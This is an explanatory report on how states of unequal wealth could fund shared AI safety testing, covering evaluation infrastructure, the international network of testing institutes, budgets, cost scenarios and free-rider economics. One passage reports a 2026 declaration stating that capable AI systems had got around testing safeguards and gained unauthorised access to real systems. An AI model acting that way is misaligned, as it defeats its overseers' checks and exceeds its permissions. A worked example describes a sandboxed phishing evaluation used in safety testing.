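# How Unequal States Can Pay for Shared AI Safety Testing

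## What shared AI testing is and who pays for it now

An AI safety evaluation aims to find out what dangerous things an AI system can do and how it behaves. The companies that build advanced AI test their own products. Since late 2023, a number of governments have also set up AI safety institutes, because they want evidence from someone other than the maker when they decide how to treat a new system. These institutes test advanced systems or study how to test them. Testing takes rare skills, a great deal of computing power and the cooperation of developers, and many states cannot secure all three alone. Pooling resources would spread the cost. So far, states have shared some of the work, but each has paid for its own part.

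### One test, step by step

In 2025 several institutes jointly tested AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a web browser or an email account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at Kenya's institute translated test data into Kiswahili and wrote tasks on fraud, impersonation and phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. The phishing example below is invented, including its numbers, but its steps mostly follow the *Best Practice* document (2026) of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of ten governments' testing bodies.

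The testers first decide to measure how often the agent carries out a phishing job when a user asks for one. Then they write 200 tasks. One task might tell the agent to contact a mobile-money service's customers in the company's name and collect their PINs. Half the tasks are in Kiswahili, because safeguards that hold in one language may fail in another. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with fake customers and a fake mail server, so no real person receives its messages.

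Next the testers reword the instructions and adjust the settings until they see the most the agent can do. They call this capability elicitation. Without it, an agent that fails because of badly worded instructions looks safer than it is. A second program, often another language model, grades each attempt against written criteria, and people check a sample of its grades.

Suppose the agent completes 60 of the 200 tasks, or 30%. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share completed and n is the number of tasks. Here it is about 6 percentage points either way. Cutting it to about 3 points would take 800 tasks, and so roughly four times the computing and grading.

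Everything such a test depends on goes by the name of evaluation infrastructure. For the phishing test it consists of:

- staff who can write the tasks, build the sandbox and interpret the results, including people who know how fraud works in the places concerned
- computing power to run the agent and the grader through every task, usually several times
- access to the model, at the least permission to send it requests and read its replies, and for many rigorous tests a view of its internal workings as well
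- test sets, meaning the tasks and the grading criteria, which testers often keep private because a model that has trained on them will score too high
- software that runs the tasks, records what the agent did and scores it
- secure premises, both rooms and computer systems, for confidential models and for results that could help a criminal
- lasting funding, with the agreements and institutions that keep everything else available when the next model comes out

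Adan and colleagues leave staff and secure premises out of their definition, but neither is cheap, and a shared facility would have to pay for both. States already share much of the software. The UK's institute gives away a testing program called Inspect, and a foundation in Singapore offers one called Moonshot. In both cases, one country's institutions develop the tool and evaluators anywhere can use it.

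### The Network and its money

The Network grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Ten members launched it in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the US institute was the first chair. They set out to research AI safety, develop best practices for testing, find common ways to interpret test results, and include more countries by sharing information.

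They also tested together. The first exercise tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International…* (2024), a summary published for the launch, reports one lesson from the exercise, that small differences in method can change the result. (NIST is the US standards agency, which housed the American institute.) Two institutes that each test the same model in their own way may therefore report different risks, which is a practical argument for shared testing. Two more exercises followed, in which members had very unequal roles. The United States took no part in the last one, and Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later exercises.

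In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members adopted the present name, which omits the word "safety", and narrowed their focus to the science of measurement and evaluation. The UK became Network Coordinator. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, the *Best Practice* document. It takes outside evaluators through choosing a goal, picking existing tests that fit it, running them and finding errors. It covers only tests that a computer can grade. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of whether AI helps people do harm, and tests of agents, although its practices apply to many agent tests. The members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance leaves open whether a cheaper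 version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice, which matters especially to institutes with little money.

How much cooperation remains is disputed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a paper from April 2026, describes the Network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. That description is fair for testing but fits the writing of guidance less well, since the July document lists the United States among the ten members and builds on a NIST text.

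Each member pays for its own institute out of public funds. Two years after the Network's launch, there is no public sign of a common budget. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), which announced the new name and the coordinator, does not mention dues, a joint account or a paid secretariat, and neither does the British institute's report from Seoul. A small fund could exist without public notice, but the Network's form makes one unlikely. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the Network just before its launch as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal decision-making rules. It proposed a secretariat and a joint funding mechanism, partly to support members that lack the resources to join working groups.

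The one large sum announced at the launch was more than $11 million, as reported by NIST, for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-made images, sound and text that people may take for real. The United States designated $3.8 million through USAID, then its aid agency, for AI work in partner countries, including research on synthetic content. Australia put in about $1.4 million a year through its national science agency, and South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute. The Knight Foundation committed $3 million, the AI Safety Fund (a non-profit that developers and philanthropies support) $1 million, and the Omidyar Network $250,000. The total is just over $11 million with one year of Korean money and nearly $17 million with all four. The funders did not pool this money, either for the research or for the joint tests.

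### Two declarations in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a group of governments in issuing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time.) The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also want UN member states to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable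 verification and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The institution's proposed functions don't include running tests, though verification might come to include it.

Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the first version of the call. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova. A day later the journalist Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted the absence of the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The call stayed open to further signatures. It contains nothing about money. Its most expensive request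 is access for all regions, and no signatory offered to pay for it.

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and the meeting produced a second text. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available in a Dutch government copy, goes further on testing. Its signatories undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared standards, tools and methods. They see a role for the Network in making countries' tests easier to compare and in opening methods and results to states in every part of the world. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results. The developers among them promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators,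 but "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which leaves them much discretion.

Here too, nobody promises to pay. The word "resources" occurs once, in a sentence about how developers should govern themselves. A public repository needs an owner and staff to keep it current, and the signatories named neither. It also could not hold everything that a shared facility would need. In a post that the British institute summarised in July, Canada's institute argued for withholding sensitive material, such as test data on chemical, biological or cyber attacks, to prevent misuse and to keep models from training on it.

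The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the declaration, lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch copy, dated 10 November, lists nine states and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI had dropped off. The Dutch copy also adds "verification" to what the signatories call urgent. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

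The Network's members divided over the two texts, on the lists of 21 September and 10 November:

| Network member | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | signed | – |
| Canada | signed | signed |
| European Union | signed (Commission) | – |
| France | – | signed |
| Japan | – | signed |
| Kenya | signed | – |
| South Korea | – | – |
| Singapore | signed | – |
| United Kingdom | – | signed |
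| United States | – | – |

Only Canada appears in both columns, so anyone trying to turn these promises into a paying membership would have no existing group to start from.

### Four ways to pay

International bodies and regulators already use four arrangements that could finance a shared testing facility, alone or in combination.

- Assessed contributions are payments that membership of an organisation obliges a state to make. The members agree on a formula, often one that follows the size of each economy, and it fixes each state's share of the budget. Many formulas include a ceiling and a floor, the largest and smallest share that any one member can pay.
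- A donor trust fund is an account that holds voluntary contributions, money that states, foundations or companies give by choice and can stop giving. A trustee runs it under agreed rules. Donors may earmark their money, which means they allow its use only for a purpose they name.
- An industry levy is a compulsory charge on companies, in this case on AI developers, that pays for testing or supervision. A public authority collects it under a law that sets who owes it and how much.
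- Under a hosting arrangement one state houses the shared facility and pays part of its cost, in return for agreed rights and duties. Much of what the host gives may come in kind, as buildings, equipment, staff or computing time.

### Three kinds of inequality

States that might share a facility differ in income and may also face different testing costs. Adan and colleagues point out that providers of computing power charge in US dollars, so the same test becomes more expensive for a state when its currency falls. Models also tend to cost more to run, for the same useful output, in languages with little training data. A poorer state may therefore pay more to test an agent in its own language than a rich state pays for a test in English.

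A country's technical skill depends on how many of its people can design and run these tests, and on whether they have computers to practise on. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. States with more skill also tend to get more authority. The membership plan that Adan, Guest and Araujo drew up for the Network would give votes to states with established institutes, while states just starting out would join working groups without a vote.

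Access to models also depends on where the leading developers are based. Developers decide who may examine their models and how closely, and the government best placed to overrule them is usually their own. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. China also has strong developers but is not in the Network. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, and both companies signed in Paris alongside their governments. Most other states depend on a foreign company's consent. Adan, Guest and Araujo warned that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they expect it to pass on the results.

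A country can rank high on one scale and low on another. Singapore is rich, and its institute helped to lead the Network's first joint test, but none of the leading developers is Singaporean. Kenya has less money than any other member, yet its staff supplied the fraud tasks and the Kiswahili that the 2025 exercise needed. A formula based on national income alone would not reflect either country's position, and it would give no weight to the power to open a leading developer's models to testers.

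## Working out what to share and what it costs

States save money by sharing anything that costs the same however many of them use it. Suppose a secure testing site costs $2 million a year to run. Eight states would spend $16 million a year on separate sites but only $2 million on a shared one, or $250,000 each. Other costs rise with every state that joins, so sharing saves little on them. If members split the common costs equally, each pays F/n + v a year, where F is the cost of everything they use in common, n is the number of members, and v is the cost of whatever that member alone needs. As membership grows, F/n shrinks towards zero and v stays the same. Designers therefore need to know which parts of the evaluation infrastructure belong in F.

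### Part by part

Almost all of the software should be shared, and some of it is already free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use the British institute's Inspect program. A new facility would need engineers to adapt Inspect but would not have to write its own program. It would depend on Britain for updates, but because the code is open, it could maintain its own copy if Britain stopped.

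Sharing secure premises also greatly reduces the cost per member, because one guarded building with isolated computers can serve everyone. But a member that wants to read confidential results at home still needs its own secure room, and some members may not trust the others with the results at all. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, lists the fear of leaks among the barriers that people overlook when they assume that an international body lacks only money.

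Sharing specialist staff saves money because states don't each have to hire a full-time expert for part-time work. An expert on biological weapons has to examine a new model only once, however many states share the cost. A small state might need that expert for three weeks a year, and few experts would take a job on those terms. The drawback is that the expertise is concentrated in one city, and members who send nobody there learn little.

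Computing costs fall partly in F and partly in v. If eight institutes each run the same cyberattack test on the same model, seven of the runs are mostly waste, although a second run can catch errors. But a member that wants a figure for its own language as precise as the one in the phishing example needs 200 tasks in that language. Eight languages need 1,600 tasks, and the computing bill rises in proportion.

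How much of the test writing states can share depends on the subject. Chemists can write one set of questions about nerve agents for everybody, and translators can put it into other languages. Fraud tests are harder to share, because a convincing scam in Kenya imitates a mobile-money company and one elsewhere imitates a bank or a tax office. People who know the place have to write those tasks, as Kenyan staff did for the joint exercise in 2025.

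Each government also has to decide what to do about the results, so it needs a few officials at home who can understand them. Shared budgets never include the cost of these officials, which is the greatest burden for the states with the fewest specialists.

### What money did not buy in September 2026

Developers charge per request for access to released models, but access before release isn't sold and depends on the developer's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, still lost early access to American models for part of the autumn.

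On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to certain US organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

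Stan also recalls Bloomberg's report that, earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An order like that would stop even a customer willing to pay the full price.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the September request and that developers could again give Britain early access. The reason for the change is unclear. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the institute may have been without Mythos 5.1 for longer.

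Developers let the institute test their models voluntarily, and it could not compel them to unless Parliament passed a law. Even then, an American company might have to choose between a British law and a request from the White House.

Pooling money would help states secure developers' cooperation only indirectly. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the think tank CFG, reports anecdotal remarks from developers that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. A well-staffed shared facility might attract developers for the same reason. A group of states could also make testing a legal condition of selling AI in their markets. Among the bodies that CFG compared, only the European Union's AI Office had regulatory powers. Each state would have to pass the law, and developers could more easily stay out of a smaller combined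 market.

States that budget cautiously would therefore pay for tests that staff can run on released models with ordinary paid access, and treat early access as a bonus. These tests come too late to stop a release, but they can still help states decide whether to use a model in a hospital or a tax office.

### What national institutes spend

The British institute has by far the largest budget. The June 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. That makes the British budget about $80 million a year, or £60 million at October's rate of about $1.34 to the pound (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). This would fit £240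 million spread over four years. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gives no period for the money. If spread over three years, it would raise the yearly total to about $134 million.

In the United States, officials and legislators disagree about how much money the centre needs. For fiscal 2026 Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million. A bill in the House of Representatives would authorise $20 million a year for the centre until 2032,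 though Congress would still have to vote the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment he then withdrew. He admitted that nobody could yet know how much money the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In June 2026, proposals for one existing institute, which had been testing models for about two years, differed by a factor of five. Cost estimates for a new institute are likely to be at least as uncertain.

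| Body | Latest figure found | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240m (2025), plus £120m (2026) | about $80m a year before the new money |
| US centre at NIST | up to $10m for fiscal 2026; $28m requested for 2027 | $10m–$11m a year |
| Canadian institute | C$50m over five years (2024) | C$10m a year |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m (2024) | set-up money, and the office also enforces the AI Act |
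| Singaporean institute | S$50m, about US$37m (2022) | set-up grant to the centre that became the institute |

The last three rows come from CFG and are at least two years old. CFG could not establish what Japan and France spend. The table also mixes yearly budgets with set-up money, so comparisons between rows can mislead. Curl compared Britain's £100 million with America's $10 million, a ratio of about thirteen to one, but CFG describes the £100 million as an initial investment. The ratio of yearly budgets is closer to eight to one.

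Published budgets probably understate what testing costs, because national institutes are part of larger organisations. The American centre belongs to NIST, which has other staff working on AI measurement and presumably provides much of the administration. The British institute developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which launched the Isambard-AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol in July 2025. The Spending Review also funded a twentyfold expansion of Britain's public computing for AI research, separately from the institute's £240 million. If the institute's staff use such machines, its budget leaves out part of their computing costs. A free-standing international facility would have to pay for all of this itself.

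Small states could save the whole sum by reading what the large institutes publish, but only if those institutes keep publishing. The American centre stopped releasing its reports on AI systems this year, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By November it had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the British institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A foreign government that relies on either institute's findings has no say in what the institute tests or releases, though these changes don't prove that politicians will interfere with the findings.

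### What an international body might cost

Curl estimated what an international AI organisation would cost from the budgets of 20 existing ones. These range from about $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science, to $3 billion for the International Space Station. Curl sorted the organisations by function and gave a cost range for each function.

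| Function | What the body would do | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | collect and summarise what researchers know | $5m–$50m |
| Political coordination | help governments agree on standards and policy | $50m–$500m |
| Standards enforcement | set standards and check that developers meet them | $50m–$500m |
| Systemic risk management and crisis response | hold widely used AI to stricter standards and respond to disasters | $100m–$1bn |
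| Joint research | run projects too expensive for one country | $1bn–$10bn |
| Benefits sharing | help more countries to use AI | $1bn–$10bn |

The table has no row for testing. Testing is closest to enforcement, because checking a standard requires a test, but it also overlaps with research. The British institute's $80 million is near the bottom of the enforcement range. The American centre's $10 million is far below that, in the range for a body that only writes summaries, although the centre does run tests. A government can evidently run a testing body for less than Curl's figures suggest if it accepts a narrow programme. How narrow the programme can be is a matter of judgement. Obernolte thought even $20 million was too little for the duties in the bill.

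The research range looks too high for this purpose, and Curl's own examples support this. The planned budget for America's National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and data, was $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did advanced research with $30 million of computing a year. Curl adds that research on AI risks usually needs only enough computing to test and adjust existing models, which is far cheaper than training new ones.

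Curl's comparison bodies pay for things that a national institute doesn't need, such as a secretariat and meetings of member states. A shared facility would have these diplomatic costs as well as those of a national institute. A facility with a few members in one region can keep the diplomatic costs small, but one open to every country probably can't.

The ranges are most useful for ruling plans out. Eight middle-sized and small economies won't build a joint research centre on the scale of CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, by adding a little to a testing budget. Curl also doubts that money is what holds enforcement back. Powerful states may simply not hand over the authority, and the dispute over Britain's access to models gives some support to that view. (Curl's proposals on how to raise the money, which include fees for auditing developers, are a separate matter from these estimates.)

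### An example consortium

The following illustration uses eight invented states. Their yearly economic output, or GDP, in billions of dollars is:

- A: 1,000
- B: 400
- C: 300
- D: 200
- E: 60
- F: 25
- G: 10
- H: 5

The states have a combined GDP of $2,000 billion. They plan a shared testing facility with a budget of $20 million a year, or $10 for every $1 million of GDP. State A could fund the facility alone for $20 per $1 million of its GDP. To do the same, State H would have to pay $4,000 per $1 million, or 0.4% of its GDP, which a finance minister would be very unlikely to approve for one testing laboratory.

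The facility employs 50 people at an average of $180,000. It also pays for computing, secure premises, test sets in members' languages, administration, and the fees developers charge for using their models. The table shows the budget in millions of dollars, with the last two costs combined, and how it changes if computing costs double or the facility has to raise pay.

| | Planned | Computing doubles | Pay rises by half | Pay doubles |
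|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 9 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Computing | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Secure premises | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test sets in members' languages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model fees and administration | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 25 | 24.5 | 29 |

If computing and pay costs both double, the total reaches $34 million. Pay affects the total more because it is the larger expense. A 10% rise in pay adds $0.9 million, compared with $0.5 million for a 10% rise in computing costs.

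The computing bill could double even at current prices if testers wanted smaller margins of error or more attempts at each task. If the eight finance ministries refused to go above $20 million, paying the doubled bill out of the staff budget would eliminate about 28 of the 50 posts. The remaining 22 people would have twice the computing power but would be too few to design the tests to use it.

Salaries depend on which employers the facility has to compete with. If the average doubled to $360,000 and the staff budget stayed at $9 million, the facility could employ 25 people. That average only illustrates a move towards industry salaries, and the best researchers may earn far more. The British case is somewhat encouraging, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical people to government for less than companies would pay them. But the institute was one of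 the first of its kind, is based in London, and could offer early access to unreleased models. An eight-state facility that tested only released models, in a city with no AI industry, might have to pay more for the same people.

Gifts in kind could lower the bill. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for free use of their models. Credits worth 1% of that maximum, £2 million (about $2.7 million), would more than cover the consortium's whole budget line for model fees and administration, if they could be spent on all of it. However, its testers would then depend on donations from the companies whose products they test.

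The plan is modest by national standards. It provides twice what the American centre gets and a quarter of what the British institute has spent each year, and it equals the authorisation that Obernolte called insufficient. The consortium could afford to run a few kinds of test properly in its members' languages, but not to examine every leading model for every danger, so the members would have to agree on priorities before hiring anyone.

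Once the facility exists, another member adds little to its costs. If the $2 million for test sets is divided equally among eight languages, a ninth state with its own language would add about $250,000, plus the computing to run its tests and some staff time. If the eight founders split the planned budget equally, each would pay $2.5 million, which is $2.50 per $1 million of GDP for A and $500 for H.

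## Predicting which states will not pay

An equal split of the $20 million budget works only if all eight states pay, and none of them has to. Once a shared facility publishes a finding, every government can read it, including those that paid nothing. A state free-rides when it benefits from something others pay for but pays less than its benefit would justify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes free-riding as an obstacle to AI safety spending in general, because each actor gains when others invest and would rather they paid. The temptation to free-ride differs from state to state, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of these differences.

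### What a state gets back from its own dollar

The eight states and the benefit figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose that each dollar spent on testing produces $3 of benefit, by preventing fraud and keeping hospitals and banks from buying unsafe systems, and that the states share that benefit in proportion to GDP. State A has half of the combined GDP, so it gets back $1.50 for every dollar it spends. A would build the whole facility alone, paying $20 million a year and receiving $30 million in benefit. State B would get back only 60 cents per dollar, so it would not contribute, but it would still receive $12 million of benefit a year from the facility that A pays for.

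Now suppose that each dollar spent produces only $1.80 of benefit. A gets back 90 cents per dollar, so it does not pay. No other state pays either, and the facility never opens, although $20 million of spending would have produced $36 million of benefit.

A state pays unprompted only if s × b is greater than 1, where s is its share of the benefit and b is the group's benefit from each dollar. The group as a whole gains whenever b is greater than 1. A needs b to exceed 2, B needs it to exceed 5, and H, with 0.25% of GDP, needs it to exceed 400. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if one member gains enough to pay alone. The consortium is privileged when b is $3 but not when it is $1.80.

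A joint obligation changes each state's calculation. If each member must pay a share of the cost equal to its share of the benefit, A gets 90 cents of benefit for its 50 cents, even in the poorer case, because the other members pay too. The table gives the results for the $20 million budget.

| State | Share of GDP | Back from its own $1 if b = 3 | Back from its own $1 if b = 1.80 | Joint payment ($m) | Net gain if b = 1.80 ($m) |
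|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $1.50 | $0.90 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 20% | $0.60 | $0.36 | 4 | 3.2 |
| C | 15% | $0.45 | $0.27 | 3 | 2.4 |
| D | 10% | $0.30 | $0.18 | 2 | 1.6 |
| E | 3% | $0.09 | $0.05 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| F | 1.25% | $0.04 | $0.02 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| G | 0.5% | $0.02 | $0.01 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| H | 0.25% | less than $0.01 | less than $0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At $1.80 every state does better with the obligation than without it, because the alternative is no facility. At $3 the obligation removes the unfairness, but B has a reason to refuse it, because B would gain $8 million under the agreement and $12 million if A kept paying for everybody. B would not believe a threat by A to pay nothing, since A is $10 million better off paying alone than having no facility. A's best time to bargain is therefore before it commits any money.

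The members can also write the agreement so that it takes effect only when A, B, C and D have all joined. Those four would supply $19 million of the $20 million, and each would know that staying out means no facility. The rule would not help bring in E, F, G and H, because the facility can run without their $1 million.

The assumption that benefit follows GDP is crude and may overstate how much large, rich states gain. Such a state can afford its own testing institute, so an extra shared test may be worth little to it, while a small state with no institute has nothing else to rely on. If A already tests models at home, its share of the benefit might be nearer 30% than 50%. Even if each dollar spent produced $3 of total benefit, A would then get back only 90 cents and stop paying.

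### Large members and small members

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out this logic for NATO. They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis, which would buy ten units of defence on its own, and Little Atlantis, which would buy three. When they ally, the ten units protect both countries. Little Atlantis did not think a fourth unit worth the price, so it won't buy an eleventh, and it buys nothing. If free defence makes Little Atlantis feel richer, it will spend some of what it saves on more defence, and the split will be less extreme.

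The model predicts that large members pay more than their share and that the alliance as a whole buys too little. In the consortium, suppose that the first $10 million produces $3 of benefits per dollar and the next $10 million, spent on less urgent tests, produces $1.80. A pays for the first half and stops, so the states get a facility half the size of one they would all have gained from.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on 14 NATO members in 1964. They found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a member's economy and the percentage of it spent on defence, which chance alone would seldom produce. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%. It was using troops against an independence movement in Angola, a purpose its allies did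 not share.

They found a similar pattern at the United Nations, where members owe fixed contributions. Across 97 members in 1961, the correlation between a country's size and how fully it met its quota was 0.40. An obligation helps only if members honour it, so the penalties for arrears matter. The results for foreign aid were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.77 for 1960 and a statistically inconclusive 0.44 for 1962.

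The pattern reversed for NATO's common supply depots and pipelines. Members split the cost of these by negotiated percentages, so each knew its share of any increase. The correlation between national income and the share of income spent was −0.54, and Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States in proportion to its income. That is encouraging for anyone designing a joint obligation, but some small members also had their own reasons to pay, because the depots stood in continental Europe, eventually became the host's property and brought in foreign currency.

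The percentages also apply to increases in the budget. If the consortium's members vote to add $1 million and each pays by GDP, B pays $200,000 and, at $1.80 per dollar paid, gets $360,000 back. B would vote for the increase, although it would never have paid for it alone. Olson and Zeckhauser credit a similar proposal to the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested fixing each country's share and leaving the total open.

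Later evidence is mixed. Zeckhauser has written that the pattern recurs widely, citing the oil cartel OPEC. When its members had to cut production to keep prices high, Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, made disproportionately deep cuts. This is a co-author's judgement from a case, and a cartel differs from a testing laboratory. Later studies of NATO found that the link between size and defence effort weakened from the late 1960s, as members spent more on conventional forces, which protect their owners first. This fits the broader theory that members pay more readily for benefits they partly keep to themselves, but it means that size alone is a poor predictor.

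### How contributions combine

The arithmetic so far assumes that only the total contribution matters, so a dollar from H is worth the same as a dollar from A. This is correct for computing time and for the number of languages and dangers the facility covers. Contributions to other parts of the work combine differently, which changes who will pay and whether non-payment does harm.

The value of a shared tool, such as Britain's Inspect, depends mostly on the best single effort. Once one government has built a good testing program, a second, weaker one adds almost nothing. States that build none do no harm, as long as someone has enough reason to build the good one and keep it up to date.

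The value of published test results also depends largely on the best single test, because the most careful test of a model provides most of what everyone else knows about it. But a second team can catch the first team's errors, and a good test in English can't replace a missing one in Kiswahili. A designer should expect rich states to run the main tests of leading models at their own expense, and should spend pooled money on replication and neglected languages, where the states' total effort matters.

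A confidential model is only as secure as the least secure site that holds it. If eight national sites hold a copy of the model, or can reach it, a thief will choose the one with the worst locks, and extra guards at the other seven will not help. The same applies to secret test sets. State H contributes $50,000 a year in the example and will not spend several times that on a secure room. Its failure to pay endangers everyone, but asking it to do its fair share is the wrong response. State A gains more by paying for H's room than by improving its own. It is usually cheaper to hold the model in one guarded building and let members' staff work there, so that security no longer depends on the poorest member.

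### What a facility can keep from non-payers

In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) uses the term selective incentives for rewards and penalties that reach individual members and not the group as a whole. A testing facility has several such incentives.

| Benefit | Can the facility withhold it? | What withholding costs in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Seat on the governing board | yes | little at first, though non-payers' local dangers may go unnoticed |
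| Testing time, including tests in a state's own language | yes | that state uses systems nobody has tested for its conditions |
| Training places for officials | yes | the state cannot interpret results it does receive |
| Detailed confidential reports | yes | moderate if it gets a summary, high if it gets nothing |
| Warning of a serious danger | yes, but unwisely | high, and other states share the harm |
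| Published results and open tools | no | – |

If a state expects the facility to carry on at full size without its money, refusing to pay saves its share of the cost and loses it only the benefits that the facility withholds. It will pay if the facility would withhold more than 1/b of its total benefit. If testing returns $3 per dollar, the facility has to reserve more than a third of the benefit for payers. If testing is only modestly useful, the facility has to reserve most of the benefit, for example more than 56% at $1.80 per dollar. The fraction is the same for A and H because both the payment and the benefit rise with GDP.

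Withholding an existing report from H destroys value, because sending it would cost almost nothing. At $3, cutting H off completely would deprive it of $150,000 of benefit a year to recover a payment of $50,000. The harm may also spread to member states. Suppose the testers find that a widely used agent readily carries out phishing jobs, and they tell only members. Criminals can then run the agent from a non-member state, whose banks and police have not been warned, and target customers in member states.

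*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the argument to open rivals. It compares AI with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety information, and lists risk evaluations among the areas where competitors can all benefit from sharing. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments fund the tests for the most advanced models as a public good, on the model of national measurement standards, with regular public reporting. Neither work explains why a given state would pay its share, but both give a good reason to charge for services and influence rather than for warnings. Seats, testing time and training can go to paying states first, while findings of serious danger go to every government that could act on them.

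A state that cannot pay needs different treatment from one that refuses to. Withholding training from a country with three qualified specialists won't produce the money, and it prolongs the shortage of specialists that keeps the country's contribution small.

### Unequal players in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate the effect of inequality, which in real organisations is mixed up with history and politics. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues gave the members of a group unequal amounts of money and a fixed target to reach through successive contributions. If the group missed the target, its members had a 50% chance of losing all the money they had left.

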